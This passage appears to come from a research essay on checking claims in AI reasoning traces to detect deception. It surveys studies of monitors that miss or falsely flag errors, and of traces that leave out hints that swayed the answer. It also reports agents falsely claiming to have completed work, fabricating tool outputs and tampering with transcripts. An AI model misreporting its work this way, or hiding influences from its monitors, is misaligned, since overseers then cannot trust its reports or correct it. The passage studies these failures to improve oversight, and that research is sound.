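Checkers do worse when a claim depends on an argument. Li and colleagues' security jury could see the code and a reference answer, but it matched the human label 42% of the time on one model's analyses. Always guessing "correct" would have matched 53% of the time.

The null-character case shows how a jury can be wrong even when it has all the information it needs. In the programming language C, a null character marks the end of a piece of text. The code measured a text with strlen, which counts the characters before the first null. To hold two copies of a text of length n, it reserved 2n + 1 bytes, n for each copy and one for the final null. It then wrote the first copy with strcpy and added the second with strcat.

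According to the model's argument, a null in the middle of the text would make strlen count too few characters, so the copies would overflow the reserved space. If the text is "cat", then a null, then "dog", strlen stops early and returns 3, so the program reserves 7 bytes. But strcpy also stops at the null and copies only "cat", and strcat adds only another "cat". The result is "catcat" and a final null, which exactly fills the 7 bytes without overflowing.

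The model was right about strlen but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A monitor that checked only whether the trace described the code accurately could have passed every such statement. The mistake was about how C functions behave, and the input record may not include that information.

Li and colleagues ran the same test on analyses by three models. Pooling their results gives the following counts.

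| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partially correct | Jury: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 4 | 27 | 3 | 34 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 25 | 7 | 35 |
| Correct | 18 | 26 | 58 | 102 |

The jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses (12%) "incorrect". It gave the same label to 18% of the correct ones, so the label was no sign that an analysis was incorrect. However, the jury withheld the label "correct" from 86% of the incorrect analyses and 43% of the correct ones, so the absence of that label roughly doubled the odds that an analysis was incorrect.

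Changing the instructions to require quoted code as evidence for each condition of a vulnerability didn't solve the problem, because the jury then accepted almost no analysis as correct. A second human expert with the same inputs agreed with the original labels more than the jury did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 compared with about 0.15 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The 42% figure probably understates how well such a jury would do in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose a test set with a high share of monitor errors. A jury with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was somewhat better at separating correct analyses from the rest, with an accuracy of 71% on one model's analyses and 81% on another's. Those tests were exploratory, and the Google model returned usable votes in only about a quarter to a third of cases.

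### What the trace adds to the answer

A monitor can also succeed without needing the trace. In their second study, Li and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a Stanford professor favoured one of the wrong answers. On a question about Pope Urban II's remarks on Jerusalem, the model correctly chose an answer about pilgrimages without the hint, but switched to one about trade routes when given the hint.

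A monitor read the question, the trace, the final answer and the answer key for 22 cases. The model had switched to the wrong answer in half of them and kept the correct one in the rest. The monitor classified all 22 correctly, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did too, because the final answer was wrong only in the switched cases. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that reading the trace helped. To show that a claim check adds something, a developer would need to compare it with a monitor that sees the same answers and actions but not the trace.

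*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) made that kind of comparison and found cases in which the trace did harm. Howe and Carroll trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to behave in ways that a later instruction would forbid. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests. Others learned to favour one side of a choice, such as a smaller reward now over a larger one later. For each prompt, Howe and Carroll sampled 16 responses and trained the model towards the best-scoring one and away from the worst. They repeated this ten times.

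They then gave each model a "constitution", a list of principles in the prompt that required the opposite behaviour. As training went on, the models broke these principles more often and wrote more justifications for doing so. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion already chosen. In one trace, a model argued that writing a racist essay would help society because angry readers would fight racism.

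The monitor was an untrained copy of the same small model. It judged each response twice, once from the constitution and final answer alone and once with the trace as well. In all five settings, the monitor correctly marked some responses as violations without the trace but accepted them after reading it. The number of these cases grew during training.

Part of that growth would have happened anyway, because the models committed more violations as training went on, giving the monitor more chances to be wrong. The researchers also counted only cases in which the trace changed the monitor's verdict from right to wrong. A complete comparison would include changes from wrong to right. They ran each experiment once. Still, the result shows that more information can make a weak monitor worse on particular cases.

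When Howe and Carroll used a more capable monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the trace misled it in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained. In one of these cases, the constitution called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate one. In its trace, the model misread a principle about helpfulness and played down the later reward by suggesting that it might not be needed in a year. A claim check could catch the misreading by comparing it with the text of the principle. It couldn't refute the suggestion about the reward, because the input doesn't establish whether the reward will be needed then.

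Claim checks might also reduce the risk that an argument in the trace sways the monitor. The monitor could receive one claim at a time, with the matching passage from the input record, instead of the whole trace. It would then not see most of the justification, but it would lack context needed to check some claims.

### False alarms on harmless traces

Monitors can also flag traces in which nothing is wrong. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on questions in mathematics, science and ethics. They added eight kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a piece of code that seemed to reveal the answer. A monitor then checked each response for misbehaviour.

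In one case, a hint in the metadata gave the answer as C. The model wrote, "Maybe the metadata is wrong," and kept its own answer, B, but the monitor flagged it for relying on the metadata. In another, the model ignored a planted answer and chose the correct option, and the monitor counted the disagreement against it. In a third, the monitor criticised a chemistry trace for uncertainty and "circular thinking" when the model was working through the options.

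Yang and colleagues report an over-sensitivity score of 54.7% for Qwen3-14B and a score of 2.3% for misbehaviour that escaped the monitor. Neither score is a true error rate. The researchers calculated over-sensitivity by multiplying the share of responses that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer, which treats the two as independent. Suppose a model follows the hint in 20 of 100 responses and keeps its answer in the other 80, and the monitor flags exactly those 20. The monitor has made no mistakes, but the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%.

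The monitor was still clearly too sensitive. It must have flagged at least 54.7% of responses for the product to be 54.7%. Models switched to the suggested answer in roughly 20% to 27% of cases, so more than a quarter of all responses must have been flagged although the model hadn't switched.

As a remedy, the researchers propose MoME, a monitor that has to cite evidence. It works through a list of kinds of misbehaviour and fills in a report with exact quotations, a rationale, a severity and a confidence score. If the evidence is insufficient, it should report no misbehaviour. The researchers also trained a small model on pairs of reports about the same trace, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one. The trained version did best on six of the eight kinds of hint by their measure, which combines the two scores above.

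The experiment doesn't show that citing evidence caused the improvement. The ordinary monitor's instructions already asked for short quotations, and the main comparison was between different models that all used the MoME instructions. Training lowered the small model's score from 81.5 to 52.7 on science questions with a hint about unauthorised access.

MoME quotes the trace, which shows what the model wrote but not whether it was true. In the metadata case, a monitor could quote the model's mention of the metadata and still draw the wrong conclusion. Checking a claim also requires a quotation from the input record. A program could confirm that both quotations are exact before a person or a language model judges whether they conflict.

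### Stronger monitors and monitors with tools

Many of these failures involved small or older monitors, so better models might avoid them. Li and colleagues point out that once monitors may exceed human experts, researchers can no longer use human labels to tell whether a monitor is right. They would then need other evidence, such as whether a reported attack works when someone runs it.

The larger monitor's results in Howe and Carroll's experiment support the reply. Seo and colleagues also found that a small specialised checker fell well behind the best large model on claims that required several steps of reasoning. But newer models don't always stick more closely to a source. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 ranking in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon added unsupported statements to 12.1% of its document summaries, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, though writing a summary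 is a different task from checking one.

Cost is another obstacle. Howe and Carroll note that developers often use small monitors because large ones are slow and expensive. A small monitor could pass doubtful cases to a larger one, but this fails if the small monitor accepts a bad justification and therefore doesn't pass the case on.

Tools may help a monitor more than size alone, because they let it gather its own evidence. A monitor with tools could have run the C code on "cat", a null and "dog" and seen that nothing overflowed.

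*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker of this kind on command-line tasks. For each task, the checker had to pick a successful attempt from an agent's five recorded attempts. The researchers replayed the agent's commands to recover the files it left behind, so that the checker could inspect them and run tests. A program linked claims about tool calls to the log by exact match. Language models worked out what else needed checking, ran the checks and reviewed the results. Fixed rules then turned the results into a verdict.

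The checker also limited the influence of the agent's own account. The part that set the success criteria received the original task but not the agent's trace, actions or answer, so the agent couldn't lower the standard by writing that it only needed to pass the supplied tests. The checker could not pass the final result on evidence from the log alone.

Of the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the checker received credit for 30, and the same language model received credit for 24 when it only scored the transcripts. A method received credit for a task if any of its top-ranked attempts had succeeded, even when several were tied. This rule slightly favours the checker, which sorted attempts into a few grades and so probably produced more ties than the finely graded transcript scores did.

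The advantage may come from the division of labour as well as the tools, since Sun and colleagues changed both at once. The experiment measured whether the checker could find successful work, not whether it could find false statements in a trace. Still, it suggests that a monitor shouldn't rely on the transcript when it can inspect the result. To check a claim such as "the bug is fixed", the monitor would run the program that the agent left behind.

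## How often trace claims fail and what a failure shows

Premise 3 is that misrepresenting traces fail claim checks more often than honest ones. Testing this directly would require counting the failures in two sets of traces from the same tasks, one known to misrepresent the model's conduct and one known to be honest. None of the studies below does this, but they do show that claims often fail when there is no sign that the model meant to mislead anyone.

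### Invented groups in chemistry traces

Claims about chemistry are well suited to checking because a program can settle many statements about a molecule from its structure. For example, it can check a model's claim that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid or another functional group, a small arrangement of atoms that gives a molecule some of its characteristic behaviour. In their chemistry study, Li and colleagues checked such claims in traces from four reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In the caption-to-molecule task, the model reads a description of a molecule and writes its structure in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of letters and symbols.

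The checker uses a list of chemical terms and synonyms, not a language model, to find each functional group the model mentions. On the caption-to-molecule task, further rules drop groups that belong to a different molecule, such as the substance the target was made from. Standard chemistry software then searches for the group's pattern of atoms. A claim counts as fabricated only if the group is missing from the caption, the molecule the model gave as its answer, and the correct molecule. This is more lenient than checking against the input record alone, because a model that guessed a group correctly would pass.

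In the caption-to-molecule task, 35% of the traces from Chem-R, a small chemistry model, contained at least one fabricated chemical group. In one example, the model wrote about nitrogen atoms but then gave the correct molecule, which contains no nitrogen. Across all the tasks, even the model with the lowest fabrication rate fabricated about one in seven of the groups it claimed.

These fabrications were almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. Over 3,300 responses, the correlation between a trace's fabrication score and an exactly correct answer was below 0.02. Chem-R gave the right molecule with a clean trace in 28% of responses and with a fabrication in the trace in 13%. So about 31% of its right answers came with a fabrication, compared with about 37% of its wrong ones.

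Li and colleagues then tested whether the model's answers depended on what it had written about functional groups. They took responses with correct answers, replaced the group names in the trace with wrong ones, and had the model write its answer again. For comparison, they made the same kind of replacement in the input. Among the 669 responses with results from both tests, corrupting the trace turned 34 right answers into wrong ones (5.1%), while corrupting the input did so for 276 (41.3%). In a larger set, corrupting the trace made 7% of answers wrong, compared with 2.3% when the names were replaced with harmless synonyms. Chem-R's answers seem to have depended mainly on the chemistry in the input and only slightly on the trace's statements about functional groups.

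Replacing the whole trace with one about a different molecule still changed about 30% of the right answers. Some of this influence seems to come from the fragments of SMILES that Chem-R drafts in its trace. Among responses with such a draft, replacing it with a valid but wrong structure made 11.4% of right answers wrong, twice the 5.7% for replacing group names. A monitor that checked only the readable sentences would therefore miss the SMILES drafts, which affected the answers more than the group names did.

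The intervention tested only false groups that the researchers created by altering true claims, and the model mostly ignored them. It might treat false groups it invented itself differently, though the near-zero correlation with correctness suggests that those rarely mattered either.

The 35% figure is also uncertain. One of the researchers checked 257 of the program's extracted claims without seeing its verdicts, and confirmed that 249 (96.9%) were extracted correctly. Nobody measured recall, the share of all claims in the traces that the program found. The program ignores any wording outside its list, so the true share of traces with a fabrication could be higher than 35%. But if the program extracts a claim that the model never made about the molecule, that claim will probably fail the check, so extraction errors may be more common among the failures than the 3.1% overall rate suggests.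 The models were also small, and the results may not carry over to a large coding agent's claims about files and tests.

A trace with an invented nitrogen atom loosely misrepresents the model's reasons, because a chemist could take the nitrogen as part of the case for the answer. But nothing in the study suggests an attempt to mislead. The general-purpose model that Chem-R was built from had the highest rate of invented groups, at 34.7% of claims. Chemistry training with worked reasoning lowered the rate to 22.1%, and further training that rewarded only correct answers left it at 22.6%. This looks like an ordinary weakness of language models rather than a strategy Chem-R learned, so these traces are false alarms for a developer looking for deception.

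### Links that the question never gave

A caption doesn't name every group in a molecule, so the chemistry models had to infer some of them. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a puzzle in which the input contains every relevant fact. Each question lists who can contact whom and asks whether one person can reach another. Contact passes along a chain in one direction only, and a link that isn't listed doesn't exist. Some questions list a complete chain, while others leave out one link, which makes the answer no. The names are random, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. The researchers could make the puzzle harder by adding people, up to 80.

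One of the models, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B-A22B, was given an 80-person question with a missing link. In its trace, it went through the chain and wrote "(given)" after each step, including one from Ryan James to Colin Hernandez that was not in the question. The invented link completed the chain, and the model answered yes. Nothing in the trace indicated a gap or a plan to hide one. A reader without the list of facts would have had no reason to question that step, but a program could have caught it by searching the list for the two names.

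A smaller model in the same family made a different false claim, that it had checked "all possible paths" without finding one. A path existed, and the model's trace had left out some of the people. On 80-person questions with complete chains, its traces included an average of 95% of the names when it answered correctly and 72% when it didn't. A program could check this kind of claim too, by comparing the names in the trace with those in the question.

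Wu and colleagues call this behaviour deception, based on two scores. The intention score compares a model's accuracy on complete and broken chains. A model that gets 90% of complete chains right but only 45% of broken ones scores the logarithm of 2, which indicates a tendency to invent links. A model that is equally accurate on both kinds of chain scores zero. The behaviour score measures how often a model gets a broken-chain question wrong but correctly answers a follow-up question about a shorter stretch of the same chain that includes the same gap. The researchers also asked negated versions of the questions to cancel out any preference for "yes" or "no". In most of the 16 models, both scores rose as the researchers added people.

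The researchers acknowledge that neither score is enough by itself to show deception. A model with a high intention score may sincerely see links that aren't there, and a model with a high behaviour score may be guessing on questions that are too long for it. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception.

But a model can get high intention and behaviour scores for an innocent reason. Suppose it loses track of long lists and then assumes the chain is complete. It will get long complete chains right and long broken ones wrong, which gives it a high intention score. It will also answer the short follow-up correctly, which gives it a high behaviour score. The traces fit this explanation, since the model seems to have skimmed the hard question and worked through the easier one. Its trace with the invented link was 3,130 characters long, while its trace for the follow-up,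 which it got right, was 19,033.

Wu and colleagues also suspect a shortcut, but they connect the pattern with a finding from psychology that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. They interpret the smaller model's wrong answers the same way, even though those came with longer traces than its right answers. If both short and long traces count as signs of effortful lying, trace length is weak evidence for the theory.

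The study shows that some traces contained invented links but does not report what share did. The models it tested also date from 2025 or earlier. The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored close to zero with 80 people, and current models would probably fail only on much longer lists.

### Actions that never happened

Agents also make false claims about their own actions. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed actions it never took. OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and said it reduced them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measure the problem in 12 newer models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

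The researchers asked agents to review a set of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each report with the tool log. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Every set of files was small enough to fit in the model's context, so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room.

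The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, they falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it only about a fifth of the time. The three GPT-5.6 models in the test, which OpenAI released after its work on o3, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

The researchers deliberately made the five scenarios behind these rates demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. A claim check would also catch only explicit claims. xAI's Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in 54.

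Other work from 2026 contains many similar cases, which differ in what the agent could have known. *AgentDecept* describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. GLM 5.3 FlashX, working on an Amazon return, ran into authentication errors and made up tool outputs and return numbers. Both agents had received evidence that the work had failed.

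*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes agents working among files that included one with the same name as a legitimate code module, so that a program could run the wrong one by mistake. The planted code ran in 62 trials, and the agents' final reports mentioned the security problem in 13 of them. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, but separate system logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. The denials were false, but the agents may not have had access to those logs, in which case they might have believed what they wrote.

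*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes another agent that clicked a Pay button and said it could see a message confirming the payment, but the tool output contained no such message. The agent then created real calendar events from reservation details it had also never seen.

False claims of this kind may accompany most failures in some settings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the actual state of the apps they were using. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, agents designed to signal explicitly when they have finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. This figure excludes the tasks that the agents completed, so it is not the share of all reports that were false.

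### Error, fabrication and deception

Suppose an agent writes "All tests passed" when three tests fail. This would be an honest error if the agent noticed "41 passed" in the output and overlooked the rest. It would be a fabrication if the agent never ran the tests and wrote the sentence because reports of finished work usually contain one like it. It would be deception if the agent saw the failures and wrote the sentence so that the user would accept the work. A claim check can identify the fabrication, but it labels both the error and the deception as contradicted.

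A false claim in a trace may or may not affect the model's answer. The fabricated nitrogen in Chem-R's trace seems to have made no difference, while the invented link in the puzzle apparently decided the answer. A lie is meant to influence a reader, so it may have no effect on the agent's own work. To find out whether a claim had any effect, researchers have to change it and run the model again, as Li and colleagues did.

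Many researchers avoid the question of intent. Smyth and colleagues' definition of overclaiming requires no inference about what the agent meant. *MCAIR* (2026), a method for detecting and correcting false completion reports, compares two yes-or-no judgements: whether the agent completed the task, and whether its report indicates that it did. Ignoring intent makes measurement much easier, but the resulting counts don't measure how often agents lie.

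Mistakes and attempts to deceive are hard to tell apart in practice. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, hallucinations "or possibly lies, depending on what you think counts". The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The invented addresses were probably not attempts to deceive, because they prevented the emails from arriving. A false statement about a product's success is harder to classify, because it could help the agent persuade someone.

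*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a monitor should establish before it calls a response deceptive. The monitor must identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form, and what evidence shows that the deception was deliberate rather than a mistake. The final output must also carry out the deception or help with it, so a response doesn't count as deceptive if the model considers lying but decides against it. The monitor then works through ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, harmless omission, a change of mind during reasoning, and an accidental mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. If it can't rule them out, it should not flag the response.

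Under these criteria, the invented link from Ryan James to Colin Hernandez doesn't qualify as deception. It would give a user a false belief about who can contact whom, but the only evidence that it was deliberate is that the model later got an easier question right. The Gmail report comes closer, since the agent had seen its queries fail and had deleted nothing, but it could have lost track of the task. The strongest case is that of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tested ways to tamper with those transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The intended audience and the false impression are both clear in this case, and the tampering tests are evidence of planning.

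It is especially hard to say who a false claim in a trace would mislead, because a model may write traces without expecting a reader. A false note that only the model will use is more likely to be a mistake than an attempt to deceive.

### Further evidence of intent

A developer could ask the model whether it believes the claim. Asad and colleagues had models rate each of their answers for belief (how likely the answer was to be true) and commitment (how firmly the model could defend it). When models gave deceptive answers without being told to say anything false, they usually rated their commitment above their belief, but low belief was the better warning sign. A randomly chosen deceptive answer from Qwen3-32B had a lower belief rating than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one 88% of the time on one set of questions and 86% on another. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 72% and 83%.

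Low belief could reflect the situation in which the model gave the answer, so the researchers also showed the answers to the same models in a fresh conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating ranged from 0.16 to 0.56 for deceptive answers and from 0.77 to 0.81 for other answers.

If a developer shows a model the test log and asks it to rate whether its claim "All tests passed" is true, a low rating shows only that the model can read the log now, not that it had noticed the failures when it wrote the claim. Asking before showing the log again would be more informative, although the model might then have to answer from a faulty summary of its work.

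Low belief ratings also failed to identify lies that models had been trained to tell. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. The false answers from two of these models had average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of the two, the ratings distinguished false answers from true ones no better than chance. These models behaved as if they believed the false answers, so it is debatable whether they were lying.

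To decide which answers were deceptive, the researchers used a monitor, GPT-5-Nano, which read the traces. It agreed well with human annotators, but it was instructed not to flag a response without sufficient evidence that the deception was deliberate, and much of that evidence would be in the trace. The results therefore apply mainly to deception that leaves signs in the trace, whereas claim checks are supposed to help mainly with traces that contain no admission.

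An agent's later actions can help show whether a false claim was a mistake or a lie, without relying on the agent's own account. The agent that reported a payment message went on to create calendar events for the reservation, as if the booking were real. This fits a mistaken belief better than a lie, although an agent could also do it to keep up a pretence. It would be more suspicious if an agent reported passing tests and then quietly deleted the log of the failures.

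Honest misreadings of test results should sometimes make an agent's work look worse than it is. If nearly all of its errors make the work look better, carelessness is probably not the only cause. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded reports that look complete, or that agents learned to report completion on easy tasks where they always did the work. Either could produce one-sided errors without any intent to mislead, but the researchers did not test these explanations.

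A developer can also compare what agents report when someone can check with what they report when no one can. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found a false-success rate of 3% in a setting where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44% to 52% in settings without one. Agents may have lied less because a lie was likely to fail, but the process may also have corrected agents' honest mistakes, and the tasks differed between settings. A better test would keep the task and the feedback the same and change only what the agent was told about checking.

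### The effect of the base rate

Deception may be rare, and this limits what a failed check can show. Let d be the share of traces that are deceptive, s the share of deceptive traces that fail a check, and h the share of honest traces that fail. "Honest" here means only that the model was not trying to mislead anyone. The probability that a trace is deceptive, given that it failed, is

P = ds / (ds + (1 − d)h).

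Suppose 1 trace in 1,000 is deceptive, 90% of deceptive traces fail, and honest traces fail 35% of the time, as Chem-R's did. Out of a million traces, 1,000 are deceptive and 900 of those fail. Of the 999,000 honest traces, 349,650 fail. The probability that a failed trace is deceptive is 900/350,550, or 0.26%. An investigator would have to review about 390 failures to find one deceptive trace.

If only 1% of honest traces failed, there would be 9,990 false alarms, and the probability that a failed trace was deceptive would rise to 900/10,890, or 8.3%. That is about one deceptive trace in every 12 failures, which a team could reasonably investigate. A failed trace would be more likely deceptive than honest only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest traces failed.

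The 90% is an assumption, since no study has measured how often deceptive traces fail claim checks. It affects the results much less than the failure rate for honest traces does. If every deceptive trace failed, the two results would rise only to 0.29% and 9.1%.

Getting the share of honest traces that fail down to 1% would be difficult for long traces. If a trace contains 50 checkable claims and errors are independent, each claim can have no more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing, including failures caused by the monitor's mistakes. Li and colleagues' remedy was to retrain the model on the check, which changes the behaviour the check is supposed to measure. A developer could instead raise an alarm only for claims the agent acted on, or only for those that made its work look better. This would ignore many harmless failures, but also some deceptive ones.

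The calculation also depends heavily on where the traces come from. In one set of scenarios with conflicting motives and outside pressure, Asad and colleagues' monitor classified 47% of Qwen3-32B's responses as deceptive, even though nobody had asked for false answers. If deception were that common and honest traces still failed 35% of the time, a failed check would imply a 70% chance of deception. A failed check that means little in routine use could therefore justify a closer look in a test designed to elicit deception, or in an investigation of an agent already under suspicion.

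### Acting on a failure whatever its cause

A developer may reply that the cause of a false claim hardly matters. If an agent is about to edit config files and wrongly claims that the user allowed it, someone should stop the edit whether the agent misread the user's message or lied about it. A customer whose refund never arrived is no better off if the agent sincerely believed it had issued one. On this view, checking claims is a form of quality control and can be worthwhile even if premise 3 is false.

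There is good evidence that checking trace claims is useful when the claims are about completed work. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files that agents were asked to review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew they still had to look for defects. A check that exposed the false claims would give the same warning to users who had been told the review was complete.

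The reply is much weaker for claims that barely affect the result. On the caption-to-molecule task, Chem-R's answer was exactly right in about 37% of responses with a fabrication and 43% of those without one. Discarding every answer with a failed check would lose nearly a third of the right answers and raise accuracy among the rest by only two percentage points. The failures would still matter to a chemist relying on the explanation, though Li and colleagues did not test whether such explanations mislead chemists.

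The cause also affects what a developer should do after stopping the action. If the agent misread its input, returning the right passage and letting it try again may be enough. Software can do that for every failure without involving a person, but it won't always work. In Fayyazi and colleagues' experiment, most of the agents' reports stayed false even when the agents could see the true log. A person should look at any failure that persists after such a correction. If the agent turns out to have been deceptive, the developer would also need to review its other work, including traces that had passed the check.

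## Influences that the trace leaves out

A trace can mislead a reader even if all its statements about the inputs are true. Suppose a user asks an agent to choose between two suppliers and mentions in passing that the boss likes the first. The agent picks the first supplier because of that remark, but its trace covers only prices and delivery times, all quoted correctly. Every claim about the inputs passes the check, but the reader gets the wrong idea of why the agent chose that supplier.

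This is the main objection to premise 1, the premise that traces which misrepresent what a model is doing contain claims about the input. The supplier trace does contain some, but they are all true, so checking them doesn't show that the trace is misleading. If most misleading traces are like this one, claim checks will miss most of them.

### The hint experiments

Researchers have mainly studied such omissions by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the usual procedure in four steps.

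1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The best-known results come from Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested two models in 2025. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. For hints saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

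In one case, Claude answered D, then switched to C after the researchers added metadata that named C as the answer. Its trace did not mention the metadata. A claim check would have had few claims to test, because an argument for C consists mostly of statements about the subject, which the input record can't confirm or refute.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that quizzes with planted hints are contrived. Their questions were also easy enough that the models may not have needed a trace to answer them.

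### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* replies by developing this last point. Like Korbak and colleagues, METR expects a model to have to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, whereas it can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR therefore made the hints harder to use. It chose maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. One hint gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

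METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a reasoning trace. It found only three whose traces plausibly omitted both the main reasoning steps and any mention of a clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's. In METR's illustration, a model works through the sum 7 + 8 × 2 from the clue but writes in its trace that the numbers came from a dream. The trace meets the looser standard because it shows the steps. A claim check could correct the false account of where the numbers came from, since the sum is in the prompt.

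METR also tested whether a monitor could detect clue use without seeing the clue. It gave the monitor, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the trace and the answer, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. The monitor caught 99.3% of clue use and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions, so a flag multiplied the odds of clue use by about 26. It caught 99% even when the clue was simple enough to use without mentioning it in the trace, probably because a right answer looks suspicious when the trace doesn't show how to reach it.

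A choice between two suppliers has no such giveaway, because either answer could follow from a sensible discussion. Differences in problem difficulty may also have made the monitor's test easier, since the runs with clues used problems that the model couldn't solve, while the honest runs used problems that it sometimes could. METR needed an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

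### Results from 2026

Newer models show the same contrast between simple and complex hints. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models in 2025, this time with eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint placed a wrong answer in the text around the question, while a complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. For each model, the researchers measured how often it followed a hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint.

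For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always disclosed them. The result is good news for monitoring, though Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the other models were unable to work out the complex hints silently or were less willing to follow a hint after reasoning about it openly.

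Young tested 12 open models and found that they acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Anthropic's experiment. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the difference. The hosted version of R1 may also have changed, and the judge may have counted more remarks as acknowledgements. On the same 10,276 responses, one classification method gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the rule for counting acknowledgements.

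The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer in 35.5% of cases, an expert's opinion in 53.9%, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access in 79.4%. These rates don't establish that models disclose the influences that matter most. R1 showed the opposite tendency in Anthropic's experiment, and Young's unauthorised-access hint included an instruction to use the information, which may have made models more likely to mention it.

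Irrelevant remarks are much more common in real use than planted answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) asked seven reasoning models to make everyday choices, then added an irrelevant remark that counted against the option the model had picked, such as a comment that an airline has been criticised for its labour practices. The models switched in 31% to 53% of cases. A monitor based on GPT-5 was told exactly which remark to look for, but it found evidence of the remark's influence in only 16% of the traces from those switches. When the user instead told the model to act on the same remark and hide the reason, the monitor caught 62%, because the instruction tended to show up in the trace.

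The monitor's detection rate varied widely between tasks. It detected 93% of cases in which a remark changed which software library a model chose for a coding task. In another task, the correct answers to the worked examples were all in the same position, and this pattern influenced the model's next answer. The monitor detected that influence in 5% of cases for six of the models and in 75% for the seventh, xAI's Grok 3 Mini.

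The traces became less informative when a developer took the ordinary precaution of instructing the models to concentrate on practical factors such as price and timing. The models switched almost as often as before, but detection on the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%. The instruction seems to have kept the remark out of more traces without removing its effect on the choices.

Duzan and Stickland also rewrote some remarks so that the model had to connect several scattered facts to see which company was at fault. Detection rose from 12% to 51%. This supports METR's argument, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. Some misses may be due to summarising, since the monitor never saw the Claude models' raw traces.

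### Denying an influence

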